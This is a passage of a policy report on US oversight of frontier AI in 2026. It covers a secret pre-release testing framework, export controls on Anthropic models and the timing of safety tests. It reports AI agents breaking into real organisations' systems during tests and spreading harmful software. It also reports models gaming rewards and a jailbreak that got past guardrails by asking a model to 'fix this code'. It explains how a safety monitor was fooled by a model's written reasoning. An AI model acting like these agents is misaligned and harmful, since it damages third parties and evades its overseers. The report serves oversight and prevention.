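The order's 60-day period ended on August 1. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would begin to use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

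On August 4, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to go through the framework. 高 reports that officials showed the details only to the companies at the meeting, and that some of those present were still discussing whether they needed another one, so the framework may not have been final. Attendance also doesn't show which companies joined, since the framework is voluntary. It was also unclear whom a developer should call, because the White House had put no single office in charge. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the work together.

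The most important known detail is that administration advisers told the companies they would not, for now, seek voluntary testing of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the plan. The order does not call for this exemption, and its disclaimer even mentions "publication" of models alongside release.

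The exemption looks backwards on safety grounds, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. If officials could test either an open model or a closed one before release, but not both, they should test the open one.

The case for the exemption is mostly about competition. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued that open models keep a few closed companies from dominating the market and help defenders as well as attackers. It is also harder to give trusted partners a useful head start when the developer plans to release the model to everyone, although the developer could still share the weights with them early. An open model that can hack as well as Mythos would still be dangerous. The classified benchmark could identify such a model, but under the exemption officials would probably run it only after the weights were public.

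In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). This goes beyond the order, which offers the government access only to covered models. A practical argument for wider access is that a developer that doubts its model is covered may never ask for a test.

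In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would do harm by shutting out Britain's better-funded institute. Any ban is probably not absolute, since the institute tested Mythos 5.2 before the model's release in November.

### The lawsuit over the records

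On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of the participants, the terms they had agreed to and the legal basis for the program. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and the group sued on September 1.

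Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes a White House official's explanation for not publishing the framework: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The group took this as an admission that the framework was not classified. It stressed that it was asking only for the rules and terms around the benchmark and the threshold, not for the benchmark or the threshold themselves.

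The framework was still not public on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Five days later, Protect Democracy agreed with the government to narrow its request for records. On October 30, the government told the group that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them in full, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

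It did supply an index of the records it withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which is the best public evidence about how the scheme works.

| Withheld record | Length | Date | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | July 31 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; internal deliberations |
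| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 pages | May 24 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming approved trusted partners | 46 pages | June 25 to September 17 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The messages show officials were clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials sent more than two messages a week on average. The index doesn't give the number of models or companies involved.

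The government offered the May 24 draft, written three days after the cancelled signing, as its record of the scheme's legal authority. If the government has no later legal analysis, it may believe it needs none, since a president can tell agencies to design a voluntary scheme without a new statute. That reasoning would not cover a developer that had no real choice about taking part.

The government's national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because that exemption under the Freedom of Information Act protects only properly classified information. Perhaps the official spoke imprecisely, or the framework has a classified part, or it was classified later. A judge could look into this, but as of November 6 Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds in the court documents it reviewed.

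### Is the secrecy worth it?

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Secrecy keeps developers from training for the test, and a foreign intelligence service could learn from a published benchmark which attacks the NSA considers difficult, which might show where American defences are weak. The case for withholding the names of the trusted partners is less clear, but thieves who wanted early use of a powerful model could use a list to choose which accounts to hijack, and the companies may reasonably want to keep their customers private.

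It is much harder to see why all seven pages of the framework must stay secret. They presumably set out how a developer contacts the government, what it hands over, how long the review takes and who must keep what confidential. Some of that must already be in the order, which is public. The administration has also shown the details to more than ten competing companies. Officials can share classified material with selected people, so this doesn't defeat their legal claim, but it weakens the argument that the procedure is too sensitive for anyone outside the government to see.

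The unpublished framework first disadvantages developers that weren't at the meeting. A small company about to release a strong model can't look up whether it should contact the NSA, what access it would have to give or how long it might have to wait, while its large competitors can plan for all of this. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published.

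Outside researchers can't see what the government's review covers either. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked another company's servers, and within about six weeks OpenAI and two independent groups had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Protect Democracy points out that nobody outside the scheme can tell whether the review would look for that kind of failure. If it wouldn't, the people best placed to notice the gap can't warn officials about it.

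Lawmakers who might want to copy or stop the framework also don't know what is in it. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask how it judged models and to call for rules set by law.

This problem gets worse with time because companies release new models so often. Anthropic alone released two between the date on the framework and the government's refusal to disclose it. By the time a court rules, officials may have reviewed several generations of models under rules that outsiders could not check.

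Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, agrees that frontier models need rigorous testing. Writing for Protect Democracy, he worries that the administration, which has retaliated against AI companies before, could use hidden rules to reward friends and punish critics. No public evidence shows that it has used the framework this way. But even an honest administration would struggle to prove it was being fair while keeping the rules secret, and publishing them with the benchmark and partner names removed would have little downside.

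### Who checks the NSA, and who gets in early

The NSA's decisions would remain hard to check even if the framework became public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider could catch a mistake. For instance, the benchmark might contain a task that a model can pass by a trick, or the testers might give a model too few attempts to show what it can do.

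The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from its federally funded research centres. These are nonprofit or university-run organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work for the government under long-term contracts. The centres already have secure buildings and staff who can handle classified work, so the benchmark could stay secret. They don't depend on money from AI developers. The assessors would check the evaluation, and government agencies would still make the final decision.

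This would probably catch technical mistakes. It would do less about political pressure, because the Defense Department would choose and pay the assessors checking the work of the NSA, its own agency. The federation admits that another layer adds time and expense. Because the review lasts at most 30 days, the assessors would do better to examine the benchmark and testing method in advance, then recheck only close or disputed results.

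Its other proposal concerns trusted partners. The order mentions no qualifications for them, but it tells agencies to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The government's index suggests a different group, since it describes the approved partners as coming from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. If most partners are chosen that way, a small utility that buys nothing from the developer has no obvious way to apply, though it may need the help more than a bank with hundreds of security staff.

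Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that choosing partners would let officials pick winners and losers. The White House fact sheet denies any such intention. But a software company that can use the best model weeks before its competitors gains an advantage even if officials didn't intend it, and the competitors' customers are left with flaws that the early users have already fixed.

The federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria based on what an organisation does. The criteria might admit an applicant that runs an essential service or maintains widely used software, can keep its access secure, and has people ready to act on the flaws it finds. Most small hospitals would fail the last requirement, so the criteria would also need to admit organisations that do security work on their behalf. The government could publish the criteria without naming any partners,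 and rejected organisations would know what to fix before reapplying.

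## Export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before foreigners could use two of its models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order whose clause 3(c) disclaimed any new licensing requirement.

Anthropic had released the two models on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong guardrails around hacking. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer guardrails, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations for defensive security work. By the night of June 12, the company had switched off both models for every customer.

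### What Commerce ordered

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company, until further notice, to get an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That term covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents of the United States, so it included some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying.

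He did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick apparently wanted this outcome. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Lutnick answered "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a call that evening that the company couldn't offer the model under these terms.

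The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert said in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Commerce had never used the first power before.

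Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on an approved list. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, 18 days after the order, Commerce lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day.

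### The Amazon finding

The order followed a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's guardrails. Mowshowitz quotes Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who read the report and described what they did. The researchers gave Fable open-source code with known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked it to review the code for security issues. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. Through several manual steps, they then turned its answers into scripts that tested the fixes.

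A fix can help an attacker, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. In one case Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But defenders make the same request every day, and Moussouris thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the research.

Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

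The company also argued that the bypass had not reached anything dangerous. Its classifiers, small AI systems that screen requests and answers, deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a safety margin around the harmful ones. Anthropic said Amazon had bypassed the block only for requests within that margin. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable despite thousands of hours of attempts before release, including attempts by the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute.

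The best reply is that a guardrail failed, whatever the researchers got out of the model. Mowshowitz illustrates this view with a bear that leaves its cage and eats only two flowers, which still means the zoo has a problem. He rejects the analogy in this case and proposes a test that could settle the matter. Testers would take real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos can exploit but weaker models can't. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit it using Fable and Amazon's technique, while others tried with the weaker models. If Fable gave no advantage, the bypass would not have released the abilities that officials feared. Anthropic's published comparison is less informative because it covers only flaws that weaker models could also find.

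### Two accounts of June 12

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found the jailbreak and that Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the finding seriously and moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access.

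People on Anthropic's side gave a different account in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). They said the company had notified the government several times that it would release Fable on June 9, and nobody objected. By their account, officials called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which the officials did not describe.

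The accounts mostly agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and that it declined. An official told Axios that talks had already gone on for hours that morning, so the 90-minute warning was probably not the first. The main dispute is over how serious the finding was, and the public evidence favors Anthropic's view. But Anthropic could still have been wrong to leave the model up while officials looked into the finding. Mowshowitz, who considers the finding worthless, thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down and argued afterwards.

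Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. The administration has not published an evaluation that would let outsiders compare Fable with the models it did not restrict.

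It is also hard to see why the order covered Mythos 5. The worry was that the public could get around Fable's guardrails. But Anthropic offered Mythos only to vetted defenders, through a programme of about 200 firms, and intended them to have its hacking abilities. The administration also refused Britain's request for an exemption, although Britain's institute had helped test Fable's guardrails.

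### What ended the ban

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. If 1% of attempts got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says an answer that gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect the repeated attempts. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

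According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new guardrails and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, Commerce's own testers thought highly of guardrails that Commerce had treated as inadequate, though they may have reached that view only after the order. Commerce set no score for Anthropic to reach, so it is unclear how much the new classifier mattered compared with the company's promises.

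Anthropic promised to give officials early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, along with its guardrails, and to provide staff to help them test. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Breaking these commitments could therefore lead to another shutdown, which is not true of most voluntary commitments in AI.

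Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. "Fix this code" would score high on ease of finding, since any programmer might type it, but close to zero on added ability, based on Anthropic's evidence. Officials would still have had to decide what level of risk was acceptable, but with an agreed scale the two sides could have debated these specific measures rather than just whether a jailbreak existed.

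### How using a model could count as an export

American export law covers software and technical knowledge as well as goods. An engineer who emails controlled designs to Germany is exporting them. Showing the designs to a German colleague in Ohio may also be an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export," because the rules treat such a "release" of technology as if the engineer had sent it to Germany.

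Commerce can usually impose a new licence requirement quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that certain transactions now need a licence. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the Anthropic letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

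It is harder to say what Anthropic exports when someone in Toronto types a question into Fable. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities, including the model's weights and particular answers. The weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign employees and hardly any customers. Particular answers might also qualify if they contain information needed to develop or use another controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block them.

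Commerce needed the third possibility, that any use of the model is an export, but it has the weakest support. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying code or technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought Commerce lacked this power.

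Commerce could answer that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software. In a process called distillation, someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers, so that the new model gains some of the original's abilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rules on deemed exports leave out finished programs, even though engineers can, with effort, work backwards from one to something like its source code. By the same reasoning, answering a user's questions probably isn't a release of technology just because the answers could be used for distillation.

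Both grounds in the letter raise problems. One is a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, which is an odd basis for cutting off someone like a Canadian office worker. The other, a section on emerging technologies, sets out a process of interagency review and public notice, and four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law didn't require one for such letters.

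Rozenshtein still finds the legal theory plausible on its face, and no court ruled on it while the controls lasted. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn it. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

### The exemption for published material

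Export rules generally do not apply to software that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. LawAI concludes that the government therefore generally can't use these rules to stop people from publishing or exporting open-source software. The same seems true of model weights that a developer posts for anyone to download.

The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have claimed this exemption. That argument seems weak because, though hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, none of them could get a copy to pass on.

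The export rules may exempt models with published weights, as the White House framework does. Both exemptions seem backwards on safety grounds, because Commerce could make Anthropic switch off a private model within hours, but a developer can't recall weights it has published. If officials used export controls often, they would give developers a reason to publish. Isaac Harris, who heads the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, also told Reuters it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker guardrails.

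Commerce could try to narrow the exemption for weights. It did this in the 1990s with strong encryption, software that scrambles messages so only the intended recipient can read them. Programmers sued, and their cases are still the main guide to whether the government can require permission to publish a model.

### Bernstein, Junger and the weights of a model

Officials told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him, two to one. It held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be a way of expressing scientific ideas, and that the licensing system was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. Courts are more hostile to prior restraints than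 to punishment after someone has spoken. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and didn't have to defend a refusal in court.

That ruling is weaker than its reputation suggests. The court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. In 2000 another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people can't. Because code also makes computers do things, the court said the government may regulate that function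 if it has a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. It sent the case back to the lower court because the export rules had changed.

Tech Policy Press says the fights of the 1990s settled that the government can control intangible code. That account is incomplete, because both appeals courts also found that source code deserved constitutional protection, and neither ultimately decided how much control the Constitution allows.

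Model weights are a harder case than source code. A musician can read a score, but nobody can follow an argument by reading hundreds of billions of numbers. Weights are more like a finished program in machine-readable form, and the Bernstein panel expressly left open whether the First Amendment protects such programs. But researchers do publish weights to communicate, and others examine them, check the claims in the accompanying paper and build on the results. A court might well protect a researcher who publishes weights for study while letting the government regulate the same weights because of what a hacker could do with them.

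A rule requiring approval before publication would then have a reasonable chance of surviving in court if it covered only models that had shown a specific, very dangerous ability in a test, set a short deadline for a decision, and made the government promptly justify any refusal before a judge. A letter like Lutnick's, which applied "until further notice" and set no standard for getting permission, would have most of the faults that the Bernstein panel found. The 2018 export act adds to the problem by exempting export decisions from most of the law under which courts ordinarily review agency decisions.

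This might not have protected Fable from the export controls. Anthropic wasn't trying to publish the model's weights, and whether a model's answers to paying customers count as anyone's speech is a separate, unsettled question.

### Emergency powers

The other law officials might use is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 statute behind most American sanctions. Once the President declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the law lets him block or regulate dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. In Lawfare, Ball and Frazier dismissed IEEPA, among other laws, as a basis for reviewing models because that would require stretching the statute's meaning.

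They don't explain why, but the Harvard essay gives some of the reasons. IEEPA has one advantage over the export rules, because the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services and so set a precedent for restricting a service when nothing is shipped. But Congress has barred the use of IEEPA to control "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. An existing emergency order on communications technology doesn't fit either, because it is meant to keep dangerous foreign products out of the United States.

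More fundamentally, IEEPA concerns dealings with foreigners. A president might use it to cut off a Russian company's access to Claude, but a review system would make an American developer submit a model before releasing it to other Americans.

### Is this licensing in all but name?

For 18 days, the export controls on Fable and Mythos were a licensing requirement formally as well as in practice. The Center for American Progress argues more broadly that the export order, the secret framework and the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 together amount to a licensing system for frontier models.

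An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary path. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but the government asked it to limit the first release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limit as "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

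The label fits Fable's history less well. Officials had early notice of the release and raised no objection, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved it. But the government forced Fable offline three days after the release. A licence restricts a company, but the company can also rely on it and usually gets a hearing before losing it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Mowshowitz cites, compares approval without standards to a beauty contest in which companies compete to please the regulator.

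The Center also says that experts across the political spectrum share its description. Critics on the right do object to the June action. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether the government now has a "kill-switch" for American AI companies that it can use whenever someone reports a flaw. But a power to switch models off after release is different from a duty to get approval before release, and a developer would prepare for the two quite differently.

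The Center is right about who holds the power, but "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more orderly and safer than it is. Officials can stop a model without testing it, as far as the public record shows, and can allow one without explaining why.

Anthropic doesn't object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Center, one of the administration's harshest critics, takes a similar position. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

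### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, passwords and private messages. Any further work would go through a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. The companies say these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

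This request applied to an earlier stage than anything in the June dispute, because it concerned research inside the companies rather than the release of a model. A test before release would come too late for this kind of danger, because once a model has found a way to break a widely used code, the discovery can leak even if nobody outside the company ever uses the model.

The two companies responded on December 5 with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

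The government needs no statute to make a request like this, and a company can refuse. But both companies had seen in June how quickly the government could go from asking Anthropic to withdraw a model to forcing the model offline.

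## Harm before release: the incidents of 2026 and the timing of tests

Like the cryptography findings, the break-ins of 2026 came from work done before release. Between January and July, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the computer systems of real organisations while their developers were training or testing them. A requirement to test models before release would have applied too late to prevent the break-ins, most of which happened during the kind of test it would require.

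### The Medicare breach

On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

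OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, using an address for public tip-offs, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

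The email came 83 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, and better monitoring might have revealed it sooner. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew but didn't tell the victim, which calls for a reporting deadline. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story.

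### Break-ins during tests

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. But the managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what this meant. They repaired the damage and restarted the hacking tests. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

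OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported three cases on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth on September 9. All four came from hacking tests built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

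- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database of the company's data.
- Mythos 5 put harmful software online, and 15 real systems installed it.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

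Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and found the break-in only in late July. The company had run the kind of hacking test that a rule might require, but nobody had noticed what the model did during the test.

At first Anthropic considered the cases closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It then re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript, editing the evidence that the systems were real. Clearer evidence barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as misaligned and says it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own accounts of what they believed.

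Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta promised a full account once it had the facts (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, during tests also run by Irregular. Irregular says it notified the developers in late July, but Google confirmed the cases only on September 18, after a newspaper had reported them (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

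Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google says the incidents did no damage and it doesn't consider them misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). That may be right, but Anthropic took a similar view of its own cases until it ran the experiments.

### Which checkpoint would have caught them

| Case | What the developer was doing with the model | Checkpoint most likely to have prevented the harm |
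|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Internal training or evaluation | Before internal deployment |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Internal hacking test of a model not meant for release | Before training (stopping points) or before internal deployment |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Hacking tests of the kind it runs before release | Before internal deployment |
| Anthropic, research model | Hacking test of an internal model | Before internal deployment |
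| Meta | Hacking test | Before internal deployment |
| Google, Gemini | Hacking test before release | Before internal deployment |

A check at external release would have come after the harm in every row of the table, and it would never have applied to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A check before publishing weights would not have helped either, because the developers were running these models themselves.

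"Before internal deployment" has to mean earlier than the day employees start using a model for their work. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. Many of those tasks involve running code, so the model can do damage during training. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May, during training runs. A rule should therefore apply from the first time a model can use tools, whether the developer calls that training, testing or use.

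### Before training: plans and stopping points

There is no model to test yet at this stage, so a rule can require only a forecast of the model's abilities, a safety plan, protection for the weights, and agreed points at which training must stop.

Forecasts are the least reliable of these. The research model that attacked Hugging Face was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that summer, so a forecast based on size would have predicted nothing unusual. Cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, an increase that a single check at the start would have missed.

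Even a poor forecast can help a developer decide how tightly to seal the training environment. If the forecast is too high, the developer wastes some effort on isolation, and if it is too low, the stopping points provide a second chance to catch the error.

In August, OpenAI was delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested on a smaller scale, looking for evidence that the model would behave well. A rule could require something similar, but in this case OpenAI decides what evidence is enough.

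A stopping point needs a measurement, a level that triggers a halt, and someone with the authority to order the halt. Under OpenAI's new procedure for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because the run stops if the evidence is unclear. A rule should also specify what the developer must show before restarting, because OpenAI restarted its tests in July without understanding what had gone wrong.

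Stopping a training run early can mean losing little work. In February, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. OpenAI also reports significant cost and delay to its research from its own pause.

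These are large costs, and Anthropic's efforts didn't prevent the break-ins, because those efforts mostly didn't cover tests run by outside firms. But the company has some evidence that they prevented worse incidents. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards more than the company's ordinary models did.

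Both companies chose to slow down. Requiring every frontier developer to pause would keep careful ones from falling behind domestic rivals, but it would also delay companies whose training was going well. The version fairest to those companies would require the plan and the monitoring in advance, and a pause only when a measurement showed it was needed.

It is easier to check how well a developer protects a model's weights than to check a forecast of the model's abilities. A thief can copy the weights from early in training. Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. An inspector could verify both measures without knowing what the model can do.

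### Before internal deployment: isolation, monitoring and early tests

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of practices that could serve as a first draft of a rule. Testers should use a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and confirm that it is sealed before every evaluation. They should first have the model look for gaps, under close supervision. The prompt should state what the model may and may not touch, as an instruction instead of a description. "Do not access the internet" still applies if the environment turns out to have a connection, which would make "You do not have internet access" false.

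Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. Before the Hugging Face attack, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack. Agents that couldn't succeed honestly kept looking for other ways, so removing or fixing impossible tasks would be a simple precaution.

Monitoring might have stopped that attack. OpenAI already had software that scanned its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security told Fortune she was surprised that developers weren't watching such tests in real time.

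A developer could easily satisfy a rule that required only "monitoring" with a monitor that didn't work. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 case through one of its monitors, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The monitor had treated the systems as simulated because of the model's written reasoning. When researchers hid the reasoning and showed only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. Developers should therefore have to test their monitors on past failures, including with the reasoning removed.

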